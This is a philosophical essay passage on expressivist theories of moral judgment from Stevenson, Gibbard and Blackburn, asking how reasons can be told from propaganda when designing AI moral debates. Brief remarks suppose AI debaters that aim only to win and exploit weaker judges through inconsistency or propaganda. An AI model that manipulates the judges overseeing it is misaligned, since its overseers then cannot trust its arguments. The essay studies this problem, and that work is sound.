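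It also matters what the reason is for. The threat to his membership may be an excellent reason for the man to keep quiet at the club, or even to wish that he disapproved of socialized medicine, without being a reason to disapprove of it. This lets Gibbard distinguish Brandt's complaint from that of the wife who finds the man dull company, which Stevenson's account could not do. She accepts a norm against worrying about the club, but she need not have any view about whether the threat should count for or against the policy. Brandt does have such a view, which Gibbard can describe as accepting a norm against giving the threat any weight in judging the policy.

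### Why a moral argument can be valid

Accepting norms is an attitude, so Gibbard still has to explain how moral judgments can figure in logical arguments. Consider this one:

1. Caging hens is wrong.
2. If caging hens is wrong, then buying their eggs is wrong.
3. Therefore, buying their eggs is wrong.

The argument is valid whether or not its premises are right, but the Frege–Geach problem made it hard for early expressivists to explain why. In the first premise, "wrong" expresses disapproval of caging. It can't do so in the second, because a farmer who sees nothing wrong with cages might accept that premise. If the word's meaning lies in the disapproval it expresses, then its meaning changes between the premises, and the argument would not be valid.

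One might try to explain validity by conflicts between attitudes. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* counts two attitudes as consistent if some possible world would fulfil both. Disapproving of all cruel practices while approving of factory farming is inconsistent if factory farming cannot exist without cruelty. This works for sentences that evaluate one thing, the only moral sentences the paper covers, but the farmer's conditional doesn't evaluate anything by itself.

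Gibbard's solution is to describe what people accept by what it rules out. *Communication for Expressivists* (Pérez Carballo and Santorio 2016) explains the method clearly. A possible world w is a complete way the facts might be. A complete system of norms n classifies every possible course of action as forbidden, required, or permitted but not required. Each sentence corresponds to a set of pairs ⟨w, n⟩. "Tom is a cannibal" corresponds to the pairs in which Tom is a cannibal in w, whatever n is. "Eating people is okay" corresponds to the pairs in which n permits eating people, whatever w is. Many sentences depend on both w and n.

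Suppose that hens either suffer in cages or are comfortable there, and that there are only three systems of norms. The strict system forbids making animals suffer for food and forbids buying food produced that way. The producers-only system forbids making them suffer but allows buying the food. The permissive system allows both. Combining each possibility about the hens with each system of norms gives six pairs.

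| Facts | Norms | Is caging wrong? | Is buying wrong? | Premise that excludes the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens suffer | Strict | Yes | Yes | None |
| Hens suffer | Producers-only | Yes | No | 2 |
| Hens suffer | Permissive | No | No | 1 |
| Hens are comfortable | Strict | No | No | 1 |
| Hens are comfortable | Producers-only | No | No | 1 |
| Hens are comfortable | Permissive | No | No | 1 |

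Accepting the first premise excludes the four pairs in which caging is not wrong, and accepting the second excludes the pair in which caging is wrong but buying is not. Only the pair in the first row remains, and in it buying is wrong. A judge who accepted both premises but rejected the conclusion would exclude that pair too, leaving no combination of facts and norms that fits what the judge thinks. The same reasoning works for any number of pairs. "Wrong" also means the same thing in both premises, since in each it sorts pairs by what their norms forbid. The farmer can accept the second premise because it excludes only one pair and leaves several in which caging is not wrong.

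The table also shows how a fact can support a moral conclusion. Suppose the judge accepts the strict norms but doesn't know whether caged hens suffer, so the first and fourth rows are both possible. Debater A's finding that they do suffer rules out the fourth row, and it follows that buying the eggs is wrong. Stevenson thought the link between such a finding and the judge's new attitude was usually just psychological, but for Gibbard it is logical, given the norms the judge already accepts. Logic can't require the judge to accept those norms, though, and a propagandist's argument may be valid too.

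### What is wrong with inconsistency, and the move to plans

Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that this is an improvement on earlier expressivism, but he doubts that expressivism is responsible for it. We could describe beliefs about causes in the same way, by the combinations of causal laws and other facts that they exclude, and still think that causes are part of an independent world. He says Gibbard's theory is expressivist because Gibbard denies that normative judgments are true or false and ties accepting a norm to motivation. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks both claims cause trouble.

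If moral judgments could be true, it would be easy to say what is wrong with inconsistent ones: they can't all be true. In 1990 Gibbard gave a practical answer instead. Others stop taking people seriously when they contradict themselves, which shuts them out of normative discussion, and "we need the benefits of normative discussion". Sinnott-Armstrong replies that people often get away with inconsistency, yet there is still something wrong with their views. Listeners may not notice, and people don't stop talking to their boss just because the boss's views are inconsistent. In politics, inconsistent moral views sometimes even seem necessary for success. This seems a good objection. AI debate makes it more pressing, because a skilled debater could contradict itself in ways that a weaker judge would miss.

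Gibbard had a better answer by *Thinking How to Live* (2003), which replaces accepted norms with plans. To think that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it, either in one's own situation or in the hypothetical case of being in someone else's. Schroeter and Schroeter (2005), in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, illustrate the advantage with Joe, who is thinking of courting Cunégonde. Joe can arguably have mixed feelings about it without being at fault. But if he plans to court her and also plans not to, he hasn't decided anything, and his planning is faulty whether or not anyone notices. The logic carries over with little change. Gibbard replaces complete systems of norms with "hyperplans", each of which settles what to do in every possible situation.

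Treating normative judgments as plans has its own difficulties. As Schroeter and Schroeter note, people can judge that something is the right thing to do without planning to do it, which is how weakness of will is usually understood. They can also plan to do one of two things while thinking that either would be fine. Gibbard (2022) explains in his *Reply to Commentators* that he stopped speaking of plans because the word needed so many disclaimers. He spoke instead of what people permit, require and forbid themselves to do, so that to believe an act permissible is to permit it to oneself.

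### The untaxed bet

Sinnott-Armstrong's other main objection is to the link between accepting a norm and being motivated to follow it. He says he could believe he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities and still have no motivation to report it if he were sure he wouldn't get caught or feel guilty. If accepting a norm always involves some motivation, Gibbard has to say that Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't accept this one. If a disposition to speak up for the norm is enough, philosophers who believe in moral facts can agree with Gibbard, and nothing distinctively expressivist remains. It also isn't clear that speaking up is enough, since Sinnott-Armstrong's students often defend extreme libertarianism just to see whether they can do it consistently.

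Gibbard allows that people sometimes act against norms they accept, as his use of Milgram shows. A defender could say that acceptance is a state that normally leads to avowal and action but may not on a given occasion, just as Stevenson's coffee keeps its power to stimulate even when it doesn't wake an exhausted drinker. Sinnott-Armstrong considers a reading like this and asks how we could tell that someone accepts a norm if they neither avow it nor act on it. That is a fair question about someone who never does either, but the tax cheat may well report other income or disapprove of his neighbours' cheating.

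The theory may also be circular. If I say that it is not impolite to smoke when alone, I express my acceptance of norms that permit it, but I don't call it rational. To exclude such cases, Gibbard would have to specify norms *of rationality*, but rationality is what he set out to explain. In 2022 he answered a similar worry, raised by the philosopher Seth Yalcin, by explaining permission through its role in decision-making. Permitting oneself an act is a stage on the way to doing it deliberately, and someone can know what etiquette permits without having reached that stage. Sinnott-Armstrong had warned that any such answer would lead back to the problem of motivation, so this reply works only if Gibbard's reply about taxes does.

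### Demanding agreement

When people call something rational or wrong, they seem to be saying more than which norms they happen to accept. Gibbard writes that a speaker also claims the backing of considerations that, in some sense, "compel acceptance". The speaker is making a conversational demand that the audience accept the judgment too. Gibbard worried about when such a demand is more than browbeating. A speaker who says "You must see that this is wrong" may be summarizing good reasons or trying to do without them.

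Gibbard looked for the difference in higher-order norms, which are norms about which norms to accept. Take someone who doesn't drink alcohol. If she regards this as a personal choice, she accepts a norm against drinking, but her higher-order norms would also have let her accept an incompatible one. Gibbard calls this an "existential commitment". If she thinks drinking is irrational, her higher-order norms require accepting the norm against it. When she then demands that others agree, she is asking them to do what she thinks her norms require of everyone, including her.

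Higher-order norms can also cover how people come to accept norms. Someone might hold that nobody should take up a moral view out of fear, or before hearing the other side. If she then bullies people into agreeing with her, she breaks a norm that she accepts. It seems natural for an expressivist to base the complaint against propaganda on such norms. To call a speech propaganda, in the critical sense, would be to express acceptance of higher-order norms against forming views in the way the speech encourages. But the person giving the speech may not accept those norms. A sincere fanatic may accept norms that require everyone to agree with him, whatever it takes to bring that about.

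In his 2022 reply, Gibbard also criticizes his own earlier willingness to call clear normative truths "facts". He came to think that the word can amount to "rhetorical bludgeoning". Calling utilitarianism a fact gives nobody a reason to be a utilitarian. He still speaks of normative truth, but only in a thin sense, in which the truth about what one ought to do is a matter of what to do.

Sinnott-Armstrong argues that higher-order norms lead to an infinite regress. Suppose someone accepts a norm against volunteering for any war, and a second-order norm that requires everyone to accept the first. He might still regard the second-order norm as optional, in which case he doesn't think that volunteering is irrational. If we add a third-order norm that requires the second, the same question arises about the third. Gibbard's defenders might answer that nobody needs to hold infinitely many norms.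 It is enough that the speaker would call the norm required at whatever level someone asks about. Similarly, when people take it for granted that they share some information, each believes that the others believe it, that the others believe that everyone believes it, and so on, without having to think through the levels. This answer deals with the regress, but it doesn't show that higher-order norms deserve more respect than lower-order ones.

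### Why people don't settle moral questions by tossing a coin

Gibbard thought that the capacity for normative judgment evolved to coordinate "what is in one person's head with what is in another's". This makes propaganda harder to criticize, because propaganda can coordinate a whole country. Pérez Carballo and Santorio raise a related difficulty they call the problem of communication. When Anne tells Brad that their friend Tom evaded taxes, Brad has a reason to listen, because he wants to know what happened. When she tells him that tax evasion is wrong, an expressivist cannot say that she is giving him information about moral facts, and so needs another explanation of why he should take up her attitude.

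They argue that a wish to coordinate can't be the whole answer, because people can coordinate without giving reasons. People could toss a coin, as a new community might to decide which side of the road to drive on. They could also bargain, as two friends with different tastes might by agreeing to eat at one's favourite diner and then go to the other's favourite opera. But in moral discussion people give reasons, and nobody offers to condemn tax evasion in exchange for someone else dropping an objection to cannibalism.

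Pérez Carballo and Santorio conclude that speakers must take for granted a single standard on which they ought to converge. Suppose Brad thinks that he may accept either answer about tax evasion. He could then find nothing wrong with Anne's claim and still decline to accept it, and her claim would be pointless. (Suggestions are different. One can say "That's a perfectly good suggestion, but no", whereas "That's a perfectly good assertion, but I refuse to accept it" is odd.) So Anne has to assume that, by Brad's lights, there is an answer he ought not to rule out, and Brad has to assume the same about her. If the answer could be different for each of them, Brad would have no reason to adopt Anne's. They must therefore assume that some answer is one that both ought to keep open. Since the point of discussing the question is to settle it, they also assume that they ought to end up with a single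 answer. In symbols, the speakers take for granted that

(∃n)(∀s) Ought({n} = Accₛ),

or that there is a system of norms n such that every speaker s ought to accept n and no alternative to it. The system only has to be complete enough to answer the questions they are discussing. If Alice thinks that eating meat is wrong but that nothing settles whether one should be a vegetarian or a vegan, she can still usefully discuss meat.

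Marques (2021), in *Illocutionary force and attitude mode in normative disputes*, denies that speakers must assume this much. She imagines two opera critics who have argued for years about whether Callas or Tebaldi sings better. Each knows that the other won't change their mind, yet it isn't irrational for them to keep arguing. Or suppose that Aisha tells Bei that tagine requires coriander, which tastes like soap to Bei. Bei learns something useful, such as what to buy when Aisha is cooking, but neither thinks that everybody ought to make tagine the same way. More generally, Marques argues that accepting *that someone holds a norm* is different from adopting the norm, and that the 2016 model explains only the first.

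The opera critics don't seem to refute Pérez Carballo and Santorio, who say speakers assume that they *ought* to converge, not that they will. The recipe is also a doubtful case, because Bei can treat Aisha's remark as information about how people cook in Morocco. But Marques's general point is important, because a judge may go along with a standard for the length of a conversation without accepting it, and an expressivist account of moral persuasion has to explain the judge's acceptance.

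Another of Marques's objections applies directly to AI debate. On the 2016 model, a question is under discussion only if all the speakers intend to settle it. Marques describes a 2017 Senate hearing at which Jeff Sessions, then US attorney general, repeatedly answered questions about a possible conversation with Russians by saying that he did not recall. He did not intend to help settle the question, yet it was plainly the one under discussion. AI debaters that gain only by winning may also not be trying to settle the question. So the judge cannot infer that a debater accepts any standard at all just because it makes moral claims.

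Pérez Carballo and Santorio claim only that speakers presuppose a single standard, not that one exists. They add that their argument doesn't cover people who never talk to each other. The argument also doesn't identify which standard is right, and propagandists too speak as if there were a single standard.

### If propaganda supplied the higher-order norms

Kalderon asks whether higher-order attitudes can make a moral demand legitimate, or whether giving in to the demand would still only change one's attitude without correcting it. He imagines that Edgar accepts a norm that requires him to accept that he should feel guilty whenever he disappoints people. When Bernice expects him to take the blame for something she did, he declines and refuses to feel guilty. His norms now conflict, and he could restore consistency by revising either one. Kalderon argues that higher-order norms therefore have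 no special authority, because if they did, only the lower-order norm could give way. An attitude doesn't gain authority just by being about another attitude either, since Edgar may be the unreasonable one if he is angry at Bernice for being angry.

In another version of the story, Edgar's domineering and psychologically skilled parents raised him to be obliging. He can't shake the attitudes they gave him, including the higher-order ones, but he sees no reason to act on them. If he gives in to them, his attitude changes but isn't corrected. Kalderon quotes a similar case from the philosopher Michael Smith, about someone who regards all his feelings about promises much the way an unwilling addict regards a craving for drugs.

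Gibbard can reply that Edgar and the man in Smith's example, like Milgram's volunteers, are in the grip of norms they don't accept. They would not defend those norms in a free discussion, so Gibbard need not count their higher-order attitudes as acceptance.

The harder case is one in which the upbringing works completely. Suppose a woman's government taught her from childhood that outsiders deserve no sympathy, that the state broadcaster is the best judge of such matters, and that any doubt about the broadcaster is a sign of corruption. As an adult she defends all of this freely and consistently. Her view of outsiders passes when she tests it against her higher-order norms, because both came from the same source. Any still higher norm she uses to test those may have come from the broadcaster too.

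Gibbard can say that she is wrong to trust the broadcaster, but he would be expressing his own norms, as she expresses hers. He could not discredit her norms merely by saying that she got them from other people, because most of us got ours from parents, teachers and friends, and his own account of normative discussion depends on people influencing one another. He would have to say what is wrong with the way she got hers, and she might not accept the norms he appealed to.

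But Kalderon's objection, that consistency doesn't favour a higher-order norm over an attitude that conflicts with it, also gives her a way out. If she meets an outsider and can't help feeling sorry for him, her sympathy conflicts with the norm that tells her to ignore it. She may then keep the sympathy and give up the norm. It's up to her whether she does, but the broadcaster designed the lessons to make it unlikely that she will.

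### The four moves again

Stevenson's definition counted Move 2, in which A warns that admired friends would despise a vote for B, as a rational method. On Gibbard's account, the friends' contempt may be a reason for the judge to vote in secret, but it is a reason to think buying the eggs wrong only if the judge accepts norms that weigh it in favour of guilt over buying them and anger at those who do. A judge who is simply afraid of losing friends probably accepts no such norms, and would agree on reflection that the fear had nothing to do with hens. A judge who thinks the friends are wise may accept higher-order norms in favour of deferring to the wise, and in that judge's view A has offered a good reason, though those of us who don't accept those norms will disagree.

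Move 1 gives the judge a fact to weigh. Whether the hens' suffering is a good reason depends on norms about animal suffering. A judge who accepts the permissive system in the table could fully believe A's finding and conclude nothing from it. To persuade that judge, A has to argue for different norms.

Move 3, B's point that the judge accepts similar treatment of other animals, is the kind of demand for consistency that Gibbard places at the centre of normative discussion. If the judge accepts a norm against all close confinement but also accepts that pigs may be kept in narrow stalls, no pair of a world and a system of norms fits both views. The judge has to give up one of them, and B has offered no reason to give up the norm against confinement. If the judge's norms treat hens and pigs differently, the judge is consistent, and B can only ask what justifies the difference.

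In move 4, B claims that "true" cruelty means delight in suffering. If B is only proposing a new use for the word, the claim excludes no pairs, and the norms that the judge accepts permit or forbid anger at indifferent farmers exactly as before. If B wants the judge to stop being angry at them, B needs a reason why indifference deserves less anger than delight, and the definition doesn't supply one.

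## Blackburn: judging the sensibility that produces an attitude

Gibbard could criticize the woman raised by a state broadcaster only by appealing to norms about how people should come to hold their views. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn gives judgments of that kind a larger role. On his account, people have moral sensibilities, or settled ways of responding to what they learn, and they approve and disapprove of one another's sensibilities as well as acts. He developed the account in *Spreading the Word* (1984), *Essays in Quasi-Realism* (1993) and *Ruling Passions* (1998), as part of the project he named quasi-realism.

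### Why Blackburn keeps moral truth

Dall'Agnol's *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy* (2002) is an interview in which Blackburn recalls how the project began. By about 1970 emotivism was losing support, largely because of the Frege–Geach problem. In 1977 J. L. Mackie argued that emotivists were right to deny moral facts, but that ordinary moral talk assumes such facts and is therefore full of mistakes. Blackburn thought ordinary moral talk was in good order and that philosophers were wrong to demand something in the world to back it up. So he set out to show that emotivists are entitled to speak of moral truth and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* calls quasi-realism a program rather than a position for this reason.

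Truth is the easier case. Many philosophers hold that "It's true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong". If so, anyone entitled to assert the second sentence is entitled to assert the first.

Knowledge is harder to explain. Blackburn firmly believes that there ought to be a minimum wage, but he doesn't claim to know it, because an economist might convince him that a minimum wage would stop work from getting done. He does claim to know that people shouldn't be unkind to children, since he can't imagine an argument that would change his mind. On this view, people who claim to know something are telling others, among other things, that they aren't open to persuasion about it. That fits how people talk, but the woman raised by the broadcaster can't imagine changing her mind about outsiders either. To deny that she has knowledge, Blackburn has to find fault with the way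 she forms her attitudes.

### From what people notice to how they feel

*Ruling Passions* compares a moral agent to a "device whose function is to take certain inputs and deliver certain outputs" (quoted in an Oxford Philosophical Society essay, 2018). The input is a representation of a situation, made up of the features the person has picked out. The output is an attitude, such as favouring a policy or condemning an act. The person's sensibility determines which attitudes follow which inputs, so two people who believe exactly the same things about caged hens might still react differently, one appalled and the other indifferent.

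Blackburn denies that a sensibility is a "conveyor belt" that automatically turns some things into responses. Ross and Turner (2005), in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency*, discuss his example of Jimmy, a shy new boy at a boarding school whom the resident bully teases. The input is that Jimmy is easily frightened and slow to answer back, and the output is the judgment that teasing him is wrong. More general concerns, such as wanting people's suffering to end, lie between the two.

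People's sensibilities affect how they behave, so others have good reason to care what those sensibilities are. Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, observes that we commonly endorse attitudes that come from empathy and reject those that come from fear, prejudice or fickle habit. These endorsements and rejections are attitudes towards ways of forming attitudes, and Sinclair counts them as moral attitudes.

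This view leads fairly directly to an account of propaganda. To call the hens' suffering a good reason to condemn the cages is to approve of sensibilities that respond to such suffering with condemnation. To call an influence propaganda is to disapprove of attitudes formed that way, though the critic may share the resulting view, as in Stevenson's reply to Brandt.

A sensibility also covers cases that haven't arisen, so a critic can examine how it would respond to them. Suppose move 2, the warning about the judge's friends, leads her to disapprove of buying the eggs. Her disapproval would disappear if her friends changed their minds, even with the hens no better off, but it would be just as strong if the hens were perfectly comfortable and her friends still disapproved. Most of us would think badly of a sensibility like that, whatever we think about eggs. We might think better of it if her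 friends knew a lot about farming and would change their own minds if the hens were comfortable, because her view would then depend indirectly on the hens.

Move 1, A's finding about the hens, gives the judge's existing sensibility a new input, and most people approve of sensibilities that respond to it. But an input always includes some features and omits others, so A could accurately describe the worst farm in the country and say nothing about the rest. If the judge then condemned all egg farming, we would object that she forms views about an industry without asking what she hasn't heard, though we would probably not object to her response to suffering.

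If the bully has no concern at all for other people's suffering, new input, such as more facts about Jimmy, won't help, and someone has to change his sensibility. Ross and Turner point out that, for Blackburn, general concerns like this are products of culture, so it may be possible to teach them. But a patient teacher and a state broadcaster can both change a sensibility, and we have to rely on the sensibilities we have now to prefer the teacher.

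### Separating the description from the response

Blackburn thinks it is important to keep input and output separate. His main opponent is John McDowell, who holds that a person with a good moral sensibility sees that teasing Jimmy is cruel, in a single state that both describes the act and condemns it. Blackburn objects that the bully can likewise claim to "just see" that Jimmy is fair game, and dismiss his critics as blind. If we first describe Jimmy's situation in neutral terms, we can ask whether it deserves the bully's response.

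Ross and Turner sympathize with Blackburn's general view but think that this argument fails. McDowell can also say that the bully needs a better sensibility, much as a listener may need training before jazz sounds like more than noise. And McDowell doesn't think that seeing a moral feature reveals a reality independent of all human sensibilities, so his theory doesn't justify the bully in ignoring criticism. Their objection seems right, because the bully's closed mind is a fault on either theory.

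Still, separating description from response is good advice for a judge, whoever is right about the theory. When B redefines "cruelty" in move 4, the judge can set the word aside and describe the farmers, who know that the hens suffer, get no pleasure from it, and carry on because cages are cheaper. She can then ask what attitude to take to people like that.

In move 3, B brings up the judge's tolerance of pig stalls. Blackburn says that a politician who thinks he must not lie but may break promises has a "fracture in his attitudes". A judge who suspects a fracture in her own attitudes can ask what in her sensibility produced it. If she finds that she objects to cages and not to pig stalls because she rarely eats eggs and loves bacon, she will probably disapprove of letting her taste in food determine her moral attitudes. B has then given her a good reason to distrust her tolerance of the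 stalls.

### Feeling and rhetoric

The judge may still be emotional. In an abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Blackburn sides with a long tradition that includes the Scottish sentimentalists, who based morality on feeling. He opposes writers such as Derek Parfit and Martha Nussbaum who, he says, have denied that there can be reasons for feelings, or that feelings can be reasons for anything else. On Blackburn's view, anger may be the right response to a vivid account of a hen's life, so the account is not suspect just because it makes the judge angry.

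In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist discuss the Nazi concentration camps. The realist says that people feel the proper horror only once they are satisfied that the camps were wrong. The quasi-realist replies that he takes in what happened and moves straight to horror, and that a detour through moral properties would be "one thought too many". Feelings can also be at fault. A driver who is furious at being overtaken has a faulty emotional make-up. The expressivist says of a man who lives by emptying other people's bank accounts that "It is his heart that is wrong, not his head", since such a man may reason very skilfully.

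The same dialogue contains Blackburn's most direct remarks on persuasion. The expressivist says that we put our attitudes "into the public square" and try to persuade others to share them. The realist asks whether this makes ethics a sham. The expressivist answers that people can discuss practical questions carefully, as they do when choosing a school. Only carefully thought-out views would persuade anyone, he adds, "at least before the days of populist politicians, conspiracy theorists, and Tik-Tok". Though joking, he concedes that careless views can also persuade people, as demagogues showed long before TikTok. Blackburn recommends careful discussion as a standard, but he has no general assurance that it wins.

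Blackburn also uses strong language himself. His quasi-realist explains that calling the camps "really" evil signals that the matter isn't debatable, and that anyone who doesn't share the horror forfeits "any respect". Few readers will object when the subject is the camps. But if debater A told the judge that all decent people are horrified by cages and nobody else deserves respect, A would be making something very like move 2. Blackburn can say that the contempt is deserved in one case and not in the other, but because the rhetoric is the same in both, he would be making a moral judgment about hens and camps.

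In his essay *Strawson/Evans*, Blackburn considers a related suspicion about the grammar of moral claims. The Roman senator Cato could have said "Destroy Carthage!" but instead said that Carthage is to be destroyed, as if something about Carthage required it. Nietzsche thought that this way of speaking lets the powerful pretend that their wishes have some higher backing. Blackburn replies that people need it because it gives them something to examine. Other senators can point out that destroying Carthage will require more ships, and so higher taxes, and they can oppose the plan if the consequences are bad enough. Nietzsche and Blackburn both seem right. A debater who says "Buying these eggs is wrong" has made a claim that an opponent can test, and has also made a personal attitude sound like a discovery.

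### "It would still be wrong if everyone approved"

Suppose a campaign led everyone to approve of caging hens. Most people who now object to cages would say that caging hens would still be wrong. Expressivists seem unable to agree, because if wrongness comes from our attitudes, it should disappear when those attitudes do.

Blackburn's answer depends on the difference between judging something wrong and its being wrong. Sinclair describes expressivism as a theory of judgment, not of value. If my attitudes changed, I would make different judgments, but it doesn't follow that they would be as good as the old ones. Someone who condemns torture for the pain it causes thinks the pain makes it wrong.

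Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, sets out Blackburn's argument in four steps, which run as follows for hens:

1. "Caging hens is wrong because we disapprove of it" means "If we didn't disapprove of caging hens, it wouldn't be wrong."
2. An expressivist account of conditionals identifies the state of mind that this second sentence expresses.
3. An expressivist account of negation identifies the state of mind of someone who denies it.
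4. Both the sentence and its denial are therefore moral claims. Blackburn finds the first repugnant, so he denies it.

As Blackburn put it in 1993, "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing."

Sinclair spells out the middle steps. Someone who accepts a conditional ties two commitments together, so that she will take on the second if she takes on the first. Accepting "If we think caging is wrong, then it is wrong" therefore commits her to endorsing disapproval of caging if she finds that we disapprove of it. Only someone who approves of sensibilities that take their own attitudes as input would accept this. Someone who denies the conditional rejects such sensibilities and wants attitudes to caging to depend on something else, such as what happens to the hens. So when she says that caging would still be wrong if everyone approved of it, she is considering a world in which the hens suffer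 and nobody minds. She condemns the caging there because the campaign's success changes nothing that she thinks her attitude should respond to.

Nick Zangwill objected that this makes mind-independence too optional. He argued that anyone who understands the word "wrong" knows that people can misapply it, so a person who thought her own say-so made things wrong would have failed to grasp the concept, rather than adopted a wicked moral view. Sinclair replies with two invented speakers. Freddy uses "blad" to express disapproval and counts his use as correct whenever he uses it. He can say only that kicking dogs is blad because he thinks so or because he disapproves of it, and neither is a reason for anyone to join him. Faye uses "bland" to express disapproval too, but she says that kicking dogs is bland because it hurts them, which might persuade someone. Sinclair argues that moral words exist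 to coordinate attitudes and that Freddy's word can't do this. On this view, accepting mind-independence is both a moral position and a condition of using moral words at all.

Berker's objection to the first step is that "because" doesn't mean what Blackburn needs it to mean. Suppose that an act is required exactly when it maximizes happiness. If the act didn't maximize happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximize happiness. Yet it is required because it maximizes happiness, not the other way round. So "because" can't mean the same as these conditionals, which hold in both directions. Quasi-realists therefore lack an account of what people mean when they say what makes an act wrong. Berker suggests that they begin with the "because" in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", which gives the basis of an attitude. The gap is serious, since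 debaters constantly say why something is wrong. But the objection doesn't affect the claim about the campaign, because that claim really is a conditional.

### Why a convinced judge may not be right

"The judge was convinced that buying the eggs is wrong" describes the judge but doesn't endorse her verdict, as "The judge was right" does. Inferring the second statement from the first requires a further premise, such as "Whatever this judge finds wrong is wrong." On Blackburn's reading, that premise is a moral claim, and a poor one, because it recommends adopting whatever attitude a debater persuades the judge to hold.

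Sinclair has a comparable example, the view that an act's wrongness depends on whether it makes Gordon Brown, then Britain's prime minister, blush. People who held this view would have a silly moral view, but they would not share Freddy's confusion about the concept, because they could still make mistakes, for instance about what makes Brown blush. A designer who let the judge's verdict settle what is wrong would be in much the same position. But if the judge herself reasoned "I was convinced, so I was right", she would share Freddy's confusion, because she would be using "wrong" as he uses "blad".

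A designer may trust a judge, as a patient may trust an experienced nurse. In that case, the designer approves of the judge's sensibility for some other reason, such as her record of noticing when people flatter her, and can withdraw that trust.

It is harder to explain how the judge could suspect that her own settled view is mistaken. Blackburn says she can wonder whether the view would survive improvements in how she judges. Andy Egan has challenged this explanation.

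### Does quasi-realism become realism?

Quasi-realists end up saying, as realists do, that some moral claims are true, that their truth doesn't depend on us, and that people can know them. If the quasi-realist project succeeds completely, it becomes unclear what the two sides disagree about. Older expressivists such as A. J. Ayer didn't face this problem, because they refused to call moral claims true.

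Blackburn replies that the difference lies in the explanation. In the 2002 interview he calls quasi-realism "an explanatory story". A realist like the one in his dialogue will say that people condemn cruelty because they have detected a moral property. Blackburn's explanation mentions what cruelty does to its victims, how people react to that, and the cooperation and trust that such reactions make possible. He thinks the realist's property is a "fifth wheel", and asks what awful consequence would follow from having false beliefs about it.

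This reply needs a real difference between describing the world and doing something else with words. Blackburn says that "There's a table in this room" has to match how things are in a way that a greeting or a promise doesn't, and that moral talk is fundamentally practical. Some critics argued in 1994 that quasi-realists can't draw this contrast once they have made it so easy to call a claim true. Blackburn answered that he needs a substantial notion of representation but perhaps not a substantial notion of truth. In 2002 he was still working on the notion of representation.

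David Lewis put the problem another way in 2005, as Schwarz explains in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*. Blackburn wants to be able to say that eating people has the property of being wrong, that its wrongness is independent of our attitudes, that we can recognize it, and that whoever recognizes it will be against the act. Together these claims seem to imply that people can detect properties that inevitably turn them against things, which is the realist theory Blackburn set out to avoid. Lewis concluded that a quasi-realist who echoes the realist this far can only be making believe. Blackburn replied that he wants to vindicate moral practice, not the philosophical theories people build on it. Schwarz doubts that anyone can separate the two so neatly, since the theory appears to follow from things Blackburn accepts as part of the practice.

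Blackburn should probably say that "recognize" explains nothing here. When we say "The judge recognized that caging is wrong," we credit her with the right attitude, reached in a way we approve of. The hens' suffering and her sensibility together explain why she has that attitude. If so, realists and quasi-realists can accept all the same moral sentences and still expect different things from a debate. Some realists may hope that the moral truth itself makes the better side easier to defend. A quasi-realist can rely only on the facts about hens and the judge's responses to them, so the outcome depends heavily on who is judging.

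### Blackburn and Gibbard compared

Gibbard and Blackburn each supply something that Stevenson's reply to Brandt lacked. Gibbard identifies the attitude we express when we call a reason irrelevant. Blackburn is less exact about this, since people can disapprove of a sensibility merely because it makes its owner dull company. But he gives a fuller picture of what we are criticizing, which includes what a person notices and feels as well as what she would say to defend her view. He also explains why a campaign's success doesn't vindicate it, though Berker notes that Gibbard endorses the same strategy. Blackburn's picture has a small practical advantage for someone designing a debate, because it suggests testing how a judge responds when the inputs change. The designer could run the debate about hens twice, reversing the friends' opinions the second time, and see whether the verdict changes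 with them. Irving's proposed test with résumés works the same way. The results would show what influences the judge, but the designer would still need a moral view about whether it should.

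## Whether reasons can be told from propaganda without making a moral judgment

Stevenson, Gibbard and Blackburn all treat calling something propaganda as a normative judgment, so whichever of them is right, the designer of an AI moral debate would need a moral view to tell reasons from propaganda.

These philosophers offer an account of what people are doing when they dismiss an argument as propaganda, and it lets an expressivist make that accusation sincerely. If the problem was to find out which arguments deserve the accusation, they haven't solved it, because their account leaves that question to moral philosophy.

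On factual questions, people can tell reasons from propaganda without making a moral judgment. A detective, for example, can decide that a suspect's accent is no evidence of guilt. But saying that hens' suffering counts against keeping them in cages is already taking a moral position. It is a modest one, since an egg farmer could agree and still think that cheap food for poor families counts for more. So people on opposite sides of a moral debate can often agree that a particular appeal was propaganda. When they disagree about what counts as a reason, though, they will also disagree about which appeals are propaganda. A test that both sides could apply before settling their moral differences would be very useful.

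### The search for a neutral test

Philosophers have looked for such a test mainly in their work on manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) contrasts with coercion and rational persuasion. One of the entry's everyday examples is convincing someone that her friends will scorn her if she makes the wrong choice, which is almost the same as move 2, A's warning about the judge's friends.

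Very little manipulation bypasses reasoning, though that is the most natural way to think of it. Subliminal advertising would bypass reasoning if it worked as well as people imagine, and a psychologist could detect that without having any moral views. But manipulation can also depend on reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a religious sceptic who runs for president and quotes Scripture to attract conservative voters. The quotations help him only because the voters can infer from them that he is like them. Propaganda can even supply evidence. Hyska, in *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, points out that some of it shows how powerful the speaker is, and taking that power seriously is not irrational.

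The test becomes too broad if we extend it to every influence other than stated argument. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, imagines a film of a factory farm with hardly any narration. The film gives viewers unstated reasons to condemn what they see, and those who do may be responding rationally.

Perhaps manipulation stops a person's reasoning from working properly, but we can't always tell whether it has done so without already knowing which reasons are good. In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor doesn't want to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient. Nine in ten patients survive it, but he tells her that one in ten do not, and she declines. Her reasoning has failed to get her what she wants, which is to live longer. In a different case, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit,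 gives him the best available arguments for atheism, and after careful reflection Jacques takes his own life. James has manipulated him, yet Jacques's reasoning worked perfectly given what he believed and valued. We can say that it failed only if we assume that reasoning should respond to whatever reasons there really are, and that these did not support suicide.

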